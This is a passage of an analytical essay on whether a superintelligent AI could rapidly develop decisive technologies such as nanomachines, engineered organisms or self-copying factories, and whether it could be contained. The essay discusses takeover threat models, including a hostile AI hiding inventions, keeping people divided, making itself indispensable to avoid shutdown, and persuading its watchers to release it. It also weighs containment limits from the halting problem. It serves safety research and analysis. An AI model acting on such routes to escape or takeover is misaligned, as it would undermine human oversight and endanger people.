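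Amodei lists five things that can hold intelligence back. Processes in the outside world, such as cell growth, take time however fast anyone thinks. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and ethics rule out many shortcuts. The fifth limit is physical law, such as the speed of light. He thinks only physical law is absolute, and that intelligent systems would gradually find ways round the other four limits, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells.

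The human constraints matter much less for a hostile AI. A clinical trial takes years largely because doctors need to know that a drug is safe and works better than existing treatments. Someone developing a weapon wouldn't care about patient safety, so drug development is a poor guide to how long a dangerous invention would take. The developer would still have to find out whether the weapon worked.

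Amodei, whose own field was biology, thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool, drives more than half of the field's progress. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He infers that a shortage of insight held them back more than slow experiments did. He guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

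He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though both mean at least 100 years of progress per year. The total time matters because researchers have to go through several rounds of experiments and new equipment, each with a delay that cannot be avoided. These delays would take up much of a single year, but they hardly matter over ten years, when researchers can run a huge number of projects in parallel.

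CRISPR is weaker evidence than it seems, because we know only with hindsight which oddity of bacteria deserved attention. In 1990 it was one among thousands. Luuk's β is supposed to measure whether a superintelligence would have picked it out then, and nobody knows the answer. Luuk's ceiling of ten for a perfect chooser over an ordinary researcher doesn't confirm Amodei's figure of ten, since Luuk's comes from an assumed value of β and Amodei's from a guess about biology. Amodei's estimate also concerns an AI not far above the best humans, whereas MIRI has a much larger gap in mind.

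### Simulation and automated laboratories

Automated laboratories provide some actual measurements. In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, a 2026 paper on methods, the software usually scores each possible experiment by how useful the result is likely to be and how much it would reveal, then deducts for cost and risk. Experiments still cost far more than generating text, and the software can choose only those that the available instruments can perform.

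*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies containing 63 comparisons. At the median, the reference method needed six times as many experiments as the self-driving laboratory to reach a given result. The same reduction in the 100-day project would cut the waiting from 30 days to five. A mind thinking 10,000 times faster would then finish about 20 times sooner, instead of 3.3 times.

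However, the reference method was usually random choice, which corresponds to a β of 0. Human experts don't choose at random, so the saving compared with them is probably smaller. Most of the comparisons also used old data instead of new experiments. One study used records of 2,121 catalysts and found the best ones with up to 20 times fewer tests. In another, a simulated search matched the results of 10,000 random samples in 100 steps. Physical comparisons are rarer. In one on solar-cell materials, the software tried 85 sets of conditions and found four times as many good films as evenly spread sampling did.

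The saving tends to grow with the number of ingredients and settings that researchers can vary, because random search quickly gets worse as that number rises. That would favour an AI working on complicated designs. But automation can use more experiments than people would. *AutoSciLab* (2024) reports a system that ran about 500 simulated experiments to work out how a projectile's height depends on its starting speed, a problem for which a plain grid search needs about ten. The system did much better on a problem about magnetic spins, with an estimated gain of 100 on a score that combines the number, variety and value of experiments.

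Simulation can eliminate the need for some physical tests. MIRI points out that modern AIs can learn to control robots partly or wholly in simulation. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has predicted more than 200 million structures, which would have taken an enormous amount of laboratory work to determine. But it learned to do this from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment since the 1950s. A field without such a record would have to build one first, unless the answers could be calculated from known physics with the available computing power.

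Ross King's team built Adam, a robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. King is enthusiastic about automating science, but in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) he doesn't count prediction as independent research, because people usually define the problem, select the data and decide what success means. He thinks machines can already do the individual parts of science, and that the main difficulty is combining them. He also notes that nature doesn't try to deceive an experimenter. An AI testing a plan against humans couldn't assume the same of its opponents.

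Measurement noise is harder to avoid. Averaging four readings halves the random error, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. A good thinker can sometimes manage with fewer readings by finding something with a larger effect. If a drug works twice as well, a trial needs about a quarter as many patients to show that it works. Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, and contrasts them with the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months.

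These results make it reasonable to expect AI to reduce the number of tests severalfold, and perhaps tens of times on some problems. MIRI's view requires a much larger reduction in waiting. To finish the 100-day project 1,000 times sooner, a mind thinking 10,000 times faster would have to cut the waiting by a factor of more than 300, from 30 days to a little over two hours. No laboratory has come close to that across a whole project. Today's systems mostly adjust recipes within limits set by people, so their record is a poor guide to the most that a superintelligence could save. For now, the claim that tests would hardly slow a superintelligence rests on a list of possible shortcuts, and nobody has shown that together they would save enough time.

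The answer surely also differs from one invention to another. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes that researchers pick a specific technology, state exactly what AI they assume, including how many copies exist and what equipment those copies control, and then estimate how long development would take. The estimate might be a few hours for a software flaw. For a material that has to survive ten years of use, it would depend on whether anyone could devise a quick test that reliably replaced ten years of testing.

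## Which inventions would show that the crossover point had been reached?

Nobody can measure an AI's general ability directly, but people can see some of what it invents. An invention would be strong evidence that an AI had passed the crossover point if it met three tests:

1. *Independence*: it frees the AI from dependence on human labour and industry, so that people can't stop it by cutting off power or parts.
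2. *No defence*: no existing defence answers it.
3. *Speed*: it goes from design to use faster than people can respond.

The atomic bomb of 1945 met only some of the criteria on this list. Japan had no effective defence against it. But the United States needed about three years and well over 100,000 workers to build the first bombs, so an AI that had designed the bomb in 1942 would have depended on all those people. Three years would also have been long enough for Japan to respond if it had known about the project. The speed test should therefore be timed from when the defenders find out about a project, not from when work on it begins.

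A hostile AI would have good reason to hide such an invention until it was ready. People might see only the early steps towards it, so it helps to know what those steps would be.

### Building with single atoms

*Molecular nanotechnology* refers to proposed machines that build objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out many of the details in *Nanosystems* (1992). Ordinary chemistry mixes molecules and relies on them to collide in the right way. MIRI, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, compares this to making LEGO models by shaking a bag of bricks. Ribosomes, which make proteins in cells, do better by joining ready-made pieces in a set order. Drexler proposed *mechanosynthesis*, in which a tiny arm would push each atom into place.

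One of Drexler's designs is a set of gears with about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as a molecule of haemoglobin. He chose parts he could analyse reliably, even if better ones were possible. His computer designs use sliding diamond rods because, in 1992, their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electronics at the same scale. By his calculations, a microscopic factory of this kind could copy itself in about an hour. It could run on sunlight and take its materials from the air, as a tree does when it makes wood from carbon dioxide.

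If such machines worked as described, they would pass all three tests. They would need no human suppliers, and no one has built a defence against them. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that they could multiply fast enough to black out the sky in less than three days. MIRI concludes that whoever owned the technology first would gain a permanent decisive strategic advantage.

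Molecular nanotechnology is also the last stage of the route to power that Yudkowsky offers as a lower bound. The route starts with an AI ordering proteins by email. The proteins form simple machines, which build better machines, and so on until the AI can build with materials as strong as diamond. In 2021 he started calling the final product "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase with no established scientific use.

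MIRI thinks such machines are possible mainly because living cells are full of them. One protein, ATP synthase, has a rotor that turns like a water wheel. Another, kinesin, carries cargo through the cell at up to 200 steps a second. An alga is a solar-powered factory about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and it can copy itself in less than a day. Ribosomes can make any protein they have instructions for, and proteins can make other materials, such as bone.

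MIRI expects engineers to improve on biology enormously because evolution is so limited. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage has only a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 100,000, and when it does spread, it takes 768 generations on average. Changes that help only in combination are also hard to evolve. If each of five genes occurs in 10% of a population, only one individual in 100,000 has all five (0.1^5), whereas an engineer can make all five changes at once.

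Proteins are also weak, because the forces that keep them folded are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. In 1998, Freitas used diamond's strength in a design for an artificial red blood cell that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. Nobody has built it. MIRI accepts that the design might not work as drawn, but points out that engineers need only one design that works.

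Cells prove that tiny machines can copy themselves, but they do it in water and with soft parts. Weak forces help a protein largely fold itself and drift into place, while a machine with stiff diamond parts would need something to position each one. Cells are therefore strong evidence that self-copying machines are possible in general, but much weaker evidence for the diamond machines Drexler proposed.

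MIRI also cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who calculated in 1959 that all the books ever written would fit into a speck of dust at 100 atoms per bit. Computing has since moved much closer to that density, though a modern two-terabyte memory card still holds only a fifty-seventh as much data and is larger than the speck. Feynman was right about what physics allows. But getting even this close took more than 60 years and a huge industry, so his calculation is weak evidence of how fast a new kind of manufacturing could arrive.

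MIRI accepts that the first AIs to surpass humans may be unable to build something even if it is physically possible. Its best guess is that a superintelligence could develop the technology quickly, because it thinks the difficulty is mostly intellectual and doesn't expect the need for experiments to cause much delay.

### Trying to put carbon on diamond

In 2023 titotal, who simulates nanoscale materials for a living, looked into what had become of this research. The most direct attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They planned to

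- place atoms on a diamond surface with a mechanical tool,
- use the tool to build complicated structures,
- run huge numbers of tools in parallel, and
- have the tools build a factory that could copy itself.

They hoped to complete everything but the factory by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. As far as titotal could find, they never placed any atoms on diamond, and all the publications they listed were theory or computer simulation.

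One of those papers shows why the job is so hard. At this scale a tool can't simply grip an atom and let go, because the atom has to bond chemically to the tool. The proposed tool carried a pair of carbon atoms. When it touched the diamond, the pair would readily bond to the surface too, releasing about 3 electronvolts (the usual unit of energy for single atoms). Pulling the tool off and leaving the carbon behind would then take about 5 electronvolts, while pulling the carbon back off the diamond would take only about 3. A machine could supply enough force to free the tool, but it couldn't control which bond broke.

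In the paper's simulations, a tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, and one with silicon failed every time. A later paper from the group reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation. Titotal found that hard to believe. A reader replied that the first calculation may have neglected the atoms' vibrations, which could make the higher-energy outcome more likely. Two tools that touched could also fuse, and a tool that brushed against its neighbour could pick up hydrogen from it and become useless, so a factory would have to keep enormous numbers of tools working side by side without contact.

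Only one experimental team joined the project. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had criticized Drexler's ideas but thought the research was worth doing. The team abandoned diamond after ten months. Only one group in the world had ever imaged the diamond surface the team needed, and without an image nobody could tell where an atom had landed. The team switched to silicon, which is easier to work with, and built a tiny switch that a tool could flip mechanically, but did not get as far as adding atoms to a surface. Titotal found hardly any mention of the diamond work in the scientific literature after 2013, although a reader knew of at least two private companies still trying.

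Other methods had achieved more. Researchers at IBM spelled the company's initials with xenon atoms in 1990, and in 2003 another group moved selected silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. A British team made a molecular arm that picks up a smaller molecule and puts it down elsewhere, driven by changes in the acidity of the surrounding liquid. Chemists have also built molecular "cars" with a top speed of 300 nanometres an hour, which would take about eight years to cross the width of a finger. These achievements show that people can move single atoms and molecules deliberately, but none of the devices could copy itself.

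Titotal guessed that at the 2023 rate of research, molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all. He thought that if anyone did build nanofactories, they probably wouldn't be diamond, since so many other materials exist.

### Would a superintelligence have the same problems?

One reader complained that the progress of human researchers is almost no evidence of what a superintelligence could do. Titotal asked what could count as evidence against such a feat, if not the physical difficulties of doing it. The complaint applies to only one of his two kinds of evidence. Tools stick together because of chemistry, and any designer would have to find a way round that. But the work stalled partly because it was one small, underfunded project with a single experimental team, so it is little evidence of how far millions of AI researchers with well-equipped laboratories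 would get in a year.

But they couldn't do it all by calculation. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for large systems, so researchers use approximations. Even then, a good simulation can occupy a supercomputer for days or weeks. Somebody also has to order equipment, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. A reader thought that an AI could wait weeks or months, as long as nobody caught it. That answers the claim that it could never succeed, but the delay would still make the speed test harder to pass. A fully automated laboratory would shorten the waits, but the AI would have to get it built without nanotechnology.

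Readers in the discussion also disagreed about how much the diamond machines matter to the wider argument. One thought highly engineered bacteria would be just as dangerous. Another objected that people who propose a new mechanism when the first one fails should become at least slightly less confident. They imagined someone who warns that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer finds nothing wrong with the boilers, the person says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. A third reader said the real warning was about sabotage, and that the boilers were only one way someone might sink the ship.

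How much confidence people should lose depends on why the first mechanism failed. Suppose there are ten possible routes to overwhelming power and each independently has a 30% chance of being workable. The chance that at least one works is about 97%, and ruling out one route lowers it only to 96%. But the routes may share a weakness, such as needing years of trial and error in a laboratory, and then finding it in one route should lower confidence in all of them. The history of the diamond project suggests such a shared weakness, but it is only one example.

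Titotal thought people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping an attempt to build nanomachines if they looked for one. An early sign would be a laboratory that could reliably add atoms to a strong material one at a time. A tool that could build another working tool would be far more alarming, because copying would let the machines multiply without human factories.

### Engineered life

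Engineered organisms have a great advantage over diamond machines because their natural relatives already work. Microbes copy themselves from simple nutrients, and drug companies have used modified ones to make insulin for decades. A very capable AI could presumably design organisms well beyond anything biologists can make today, including dangerous ones.

A designed disease could pass the speed test. COVID-19 reached most countries within about four months, and even an unusually quick vaccine took nine months to gain approval. It is less clear that such a disease would pass the no-defence test, because isolation, protective equipment and clean air work against many airborne germs even before anyone identifies them. However, few countries are prepared to use these measures on the scale a much worse pandemic would require.

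An engineered organism would fail the independence test, because organisms can produce more organisms and many useful chemicals, but not computer chips, power cables or transformers. An AI that killed most of the people who run the power stations would soon lose electricity, unless it already had machines to replace them. An AI with the goal of surviving would have to take that into account. The invention would still be a sign of extreme danger, because not every AI or person who might use it would be so careful.

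Biology could help with independence, but more slowly. One of titotal's readers imagined cells that could work with industrial materials such as carbon nanotubes, combining the self-copying of living things with strengths that evolution never reached. Anyone who grew useful machine parts this way would avoid some of the problems with diamond but would still need a source of chips.

### Factories that build factories

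Another reader suggested that large self-copying machines might be easier to build than tiny ones, and so might come first. A robot factory that makes more robots and more factories would need no new physics. Miners, steelworkers, chipmakers and builders already do each part of the job, so industry as a whole copies itself with human help, but no system yet does all of it without people.

Such a system would grow much more slowly than Drexler's machines. If its mass doubles every *D* days, growing from a mass *m* to a mass *M* takes

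time = *D* × log₂(*M* / *m*)

The table gives the time to reach a billion tonnes, about half the world's annual steel output. The doubling times for robot factories are assumptions, since no one has built such a system.

| System | Starting mass | Doubling time | Time to a billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's machines | 1 gram | 1 hour | about 2 days |
| Microbes | 1 gram | 1 day | about 50 days |
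| Fast robot factories | 1,000 tonnes | 1 month | about 20 months |
| Slow robot factories | 1,000 tonnes | 1 year | about 20 years |

Real systems would grow more slowly than this because they would run short of food, ore or energy, but the difference between two days and 20 years still shows how much the speed test depends on the doubling time. The factories' much larger starting mass reduces the number of doublings they need by only about 30.

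Independence depends on how much of itself the system can make. A system of robot factories that produces 99% of its own mass and buys the remaining 1%, mostly chips and precision parts, would need 10,000 tonnes of these parts to grow to a million tonnes, so its suppliers could stop its growth. The last 1% is likely to be the hardest to automate, because a modern chip plant relies on thousands of specialised suppliers. The system passes the independence test only when it can make all its own parts and supply its own power.

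Robot factories look like a poor surprise weapon because they are large, stay in one place and could be bombed by an army. But people have strong commercial reasons to build them, and could do so openly. After 20 years of growth, the army might depend on the same factories for its own weapons and fuel. The factories could then leave people without a practical way to resist, even though they failed both the defence test and the speed test at the start. Governments could watch for this by tracking which parts of the supply chain for chips, electricity and robots can run without human workers.

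### What AI discovered in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced a series of results that mathematicians had expected to take many more years. Companies supported the main ones with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean confirms that the steps prove the stated theorem, but people still have to check that the theorem matches the problem they wanted solved.

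The first was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A question about these equations is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that the equations can develop a *singularity*, a point at which the solution breaks down, in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents had worked on it. According to OpenAI, as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and translating it into Lean took another 17 hours.

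The verification is incomplete. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* adds that the published material narrows the original claim, and that OpenAI won't claim the prize.

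Credit for the idea is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same problem with AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Buckmaster said OpenAI had taken the route the two were following. Some people accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that researchers had shared with its tools. The company strongly denies this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether scientists can safely use such tools on unpublished discoveries. The dispute also affects how impressive the feat is, because completing a route that people have found is easier than finding one.

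On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that had not yet been released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* appeared soon afterwards.

In early October, OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts online at once. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that they settled 16 problems that Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin had worked on for years. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors, so not all 722 should be counted as established theorems.

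Later that month OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. The members said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

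The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, has been checked the most thoroughly. On 20 November Alpöge released the proof, which he had developed with Anthropic's Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day two organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof were correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an invalid argument. They also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

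*Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors. Some extra checks were still running on 22 November, but the completed ones had found no faults. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, although Alpöge's work also includes a more general version. The Clay Mathematics Institute describes the proof as found and formally verified in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, and expects the path to human understanding to be "arduous". It has not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

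Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude's work, though he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. Mathematicians are also reading a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI. If it is correct, the problem was within reach of an unaided human in the same year.

### Why a theorem isn't a weapon

None of these results passes any of the three tests. A theorem doesn't supply an AI with electricity or parts, it isn't an attack that a defence could fail to stop, and it has no harmful use for which people would have too little time to prepare. The mathematics magazine Plus says the Navier–Stokes result doesn't affect the situations in which engineers use the equations. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* says the Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications. Edward Witten, who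 co-wrote the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, doubts that OpenAI's proof will change how physicists work.

A possible exception is OpenAI's claim in October to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Better algorithms could have practical uses, including attacks on computer systems. But an algorithm that is faster in theory can still be far too slow to run, and experts had only begun to study the result. The same mathematical skill can help defenders. e15 reports that companies hope to use AI with Lean to guarantee that chips and aircraft software behave as specified.

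If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of non-stop work in less than four days. That shows how much thinking a company can fit into a week once its AI is good enough to contribute at all, but it isn't a sign of unusual insight in any one agent.

People also did not foresee the results. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050. Skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. In August, Anthropic did not expect the methods Claude was using to lead to a proof. OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis on 6 October, and the full proof followed 45 days later. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, in Hindustan Times'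 *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" than the weaker result. These errors weaken the case for expecting years of warning between an AI's first useful work in a field and its best work.

Mathematics is unusually favourable to fast progress by AI, though. It needs no laboratory, and an AI can use Lean to check an argument almost at once. No such program exists for a molecular factory, which has to be tested by physical experiment. Some kinds of software are much closer to mathematics in this respect, so a dangerous program could go from idea to use at roughly the speed of these proofs.

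Yudkowsky gives more weight to the Riemann proof. He called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the announcement to a private company revealing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time it reaches 15%. Understanding AI considers his interpretation possible but says it could be completely wrong, because the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

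The problem is known in AI safety partly because of Bostrom's 2014 book, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. The AI that produced the real proof ran on a company's existing computers, with a mathematician guiding the work. The proof is good evidence that AI can now carry out very long chains of original reasoning. An AI would need that ability to invent and build one of the machines above, but it would also need to cope with experiments, suppliers and people who might interfere.

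### Taking over with existing technology

MIRI doesn't think an AI would need any of these inventions. The takeover story in its book deliberately leaves out a general ability to build things atom by atom. MIRI expects a superintelligence to have some technology at least as powerful, but says humanity would lose even if no such technology were possible. An AI could instead use hacking, money and persuasion, and perhaps a very large number of copies no more capable than a human expert. If MIRI is right, it isn't reassuring that no invention has yet passed the three tests.

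An AI that relied on existing technology would need people to run its power stations and replace its hardware. They could refuse if enough of them knew what was happening and agreed to act. The AI would have to keep them working for it until robots could take over, which would give its opponents years to organise.

That dependence might protect people less than it seems to. Dictators can't grow their own food or guard their own palaces, yet some have ruled for decades, because anyone who disobeys alone is punished and it is hard for everyone to disobey together. An AI that could keep people divided, or make itself too useful to switch off, might hold power for a long time before it passed the independence test. The crossover point would then come before any of these inventions, and the evidence for it would be how people and institutions treated the AI's instructions.

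## At what level does containing an AI stop being possible?

An AI that needs people to run its power stations can get their help only through what it sends them. Containment is meant to limit what it can send, along with any direct access to machines and networks. This defence is appealing against an AI far more intelligent than we are because it should work whatever the AI's goals are, even if nobody understands how it thinks.

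### The price of a sealed box

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered the strictest form of containment. Developers would build the AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, watch how it behaved, and give it access to our world only if it seemed benign. Chalmers concluded that this was impossible, or at least pointless. An AI is no use to people unless it affects them, and merely watching it lets information out. The watchers could also release it, and a system that understood them could give them good reasons to do so, such as the diseases it would cure.

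The information an AI receives matters too, because an AI that has read human writing can work out how its watchers are likely to react. Chalmers would ideally keep all such writing from it. Today's language models are about as far from this as possible, since developers begin by training them on an enormous amount of human text.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises the same trade-off from Bostrom's 2014 book. People could isolate a superintelligence completely, for instance in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, but they would give up its benefits. If they allowed even minimal communication, they could not fully guarantee their safety.

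Between these extremes, the risk depends less on how much information a system sends out than on what people do with that information. A system that answers one yes-or-no question a day sends 365 bits a year, about as much information as 78 random letters. Yet a single false "yes" could be disastrous if the question was whether a new vaccine is safe. Nobody had to trust the source of the Riemann proof, because programs could check it. But people would most want a superintelligence's help with problems such as ending a war, where no program can check the answer.

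Chalmers still thought imperfect containment was worth having. He expected a superintelligence to get out if it wanted to, but he thought containment was more likely to work on the first systems at or slightly above human level. Developers could also slow the simulation down while they studied it. A system that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person loses that advantage if it runs at a ten-thousandth of its normal speed. But it keeps any advantage in the quality of its thinking, and it takes 10,000 times as long to produce anything useful.

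### What the halting problem rules out

In a 2021 journal article, Alfonseca and colleagues claim that strict containment is impossible in principle, even if people could define harm perfectly. Their argument builds on the *halting problem*, the problem of finding a test that correctly determines, for any computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no test can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose such a test existed. Somebody could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the test to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, the contrary program runs for ever. If the answer is no, it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the test predicts, so the test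 is wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to harm:

1. Suppose a test, Harm(*R*, *D*), always answers correctly whether program *R* will harm people when it receives input *D*.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful if *T* ever stops.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
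4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. This would solve the halting problem for every program and input, which is impossible.
5. So Harm cannot exist.

The paper calls a machine containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy would need the Harm test, so no general containment strategy exists.

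The theorem depends heavily on the requirement to allow every harmless program. A filter that blocks every program is easy to write and never lets any harm through. A more useful one would run only the programs it could prove harmless. The theorem shows that any filter must sometimes let harm through, block something harmless or fail to reach a verdict. A cautious operator can choose a filter that errs only by blocking harmless programs, but this makes the AI less useful, as in Chalmers's trade-off.

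Consider a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and does something harmful as soon as it finds one. Before November 2026, nobody could prove this program harmless. The new proof of the hypothesis shows that the program would search for ever. People never needed a general test to stay safe from it, because they could have refused to run it until somebody settled the question.

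Alfonseca and colleagues also use the example of *busy beavers*, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. When they wrote their paper, mathematicians still couldn't name the champion among programs with five internal states, because about 40 candidates seemed to run for ever but nobody had proved that they did. An online collaboration settled every case in 2024. The champion is a program from 1989 that stops after 47,176,870 steps. The proof took 35 years, which shows how hard it can be to predict even a very small program, but it was possible without a general method.

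A related result, Rice's theorem, rules out a general test for any non-trivial property of what programs do, including whether they are superintelligent or accept exactly one password. Programmers can still write a login system that accepts only the right password, and prove that it does, by keeping it simple enough to analyse.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) regards powerful AI as uncontainable, but notes that the impossibility proof works only for arbitrary programs. The proof also gives no level at which containment fails, because intelligence plays no part in it. It assumes that a machine can run any computer program and has at least one harmful action available. An ordinary laptop with enough memory meets the first condition. If the proof showed that nobody could contain a superintelligence, it would show the same about many ordinary computers.

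Strictly speaking, the theorem also requires unlimited memory. A computer with one gigabyte has a finite number of possible states, so in principle a test could follow it until it stopped or repeated a state. But the number of states has about 2.4 billion digits, so the test would never finish in practice.

Alfonseca and colleagues admit that people use their phones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, but they doubt that this practical kind of safety would carry over to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it rests on how capable the machine is, not on the theorem. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* adds further limits from logic and philosophy, but it counts control as complete only if people can predict everything an AI does. Safety doesn't require complete prediction. For example, the software that runs a chess game can reject an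 illegal move from Stockfish even though nobody can predict all of Stockfish's moves.

### Limits that bind any mind

Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro draw almost the opposite lesson from mathematics. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that no mind, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Omohundro regards mathematical proof and the laws of physics as the only two absolute guarantees people have.

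The *one-time pad*, a simple way to encrypt a message, shows what such a guarantee looks like. Suppose a sender and receiver already share a secret key of four random digits, 5394, and the sender wants to send the number 2718. The sender adds the two numbers digit by digit without carrying, and transmits 7002. The receiver subtracts the key in the same way and recovers 2718.

An eavesdropper who tries every possible key gets every four-digit number exactly once. The key 5394 gives 2718, the key 6878 gives 1234, and both keys are equally likely. For any message *m* and transmission *c*,

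P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*)

which means that seeing the transmission doesn't change the probability of any message. A superintelligence would learn only that someone had sent four digits. More computing power wouldn't help, because the transmission on its own contains no information about which number it was.

Most encryption is weaker than this because it relies on calculations that seem to take impossibly long, though nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. If OpenAI's claim to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds up, it would show that a widely held assumption about how hard a calculation is can be wrong.

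Proofs also help because people can check them without being as intelligent as the AI, and one existing checker is only about 300 lines long. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to submit their code with a proof that it satisfies rules people have written, and hardware that runs only code with such a proof. The AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker, so people don't need to trust the AI.

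Omohundro also uses this idea to answer the objection from the halting problem. In the comments on the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he replies that nobody needs to verify every possible program, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. Alfonseca and colleagues had dismissed such methods as too restrictive for a superintelligence that takes in the state of the world and works on epidemics or climate change. But programmers wrote seL4, an operating system kernel, in an ordinary general-purpose language and proved, with enormous effort, that it meets its specification.

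The objection has more force when the program is the AI itself. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a developer of software-testing tools, points out that even a small language model has billions of adjustable numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Tegmark and Omohundro agree that neural networks are too messy to verify directly, and hope to translate what the networks have learned into ordinary code. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a first step in which his team trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically converted its method into a short program, and proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly. Addition is far simpler than general intelligence. A forum review, also called *Provably Safe AI*, of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper adds that developers have to run a new network to train it, before anyone can prove anything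 about it.

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI. They argue from one of Kurt Gödel's theorems that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough adversary may find. But failing to find a proof doesn't mean that none exists. The shortest one may be too long for any computer to write down, in which case a system could be safe even though no one could prove it.

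### Outside the proof's assumptions

The one-time pad is secure only if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never used twice. Suppose the sender in the example reuses the key 5394 to send 4400, so the transmission is 9794. Subtracting the first transmission from the second, again digit by digit, cancels the key and leaves 2792, the difference between the two messages. Anyone who knows the first message can then work out the second.

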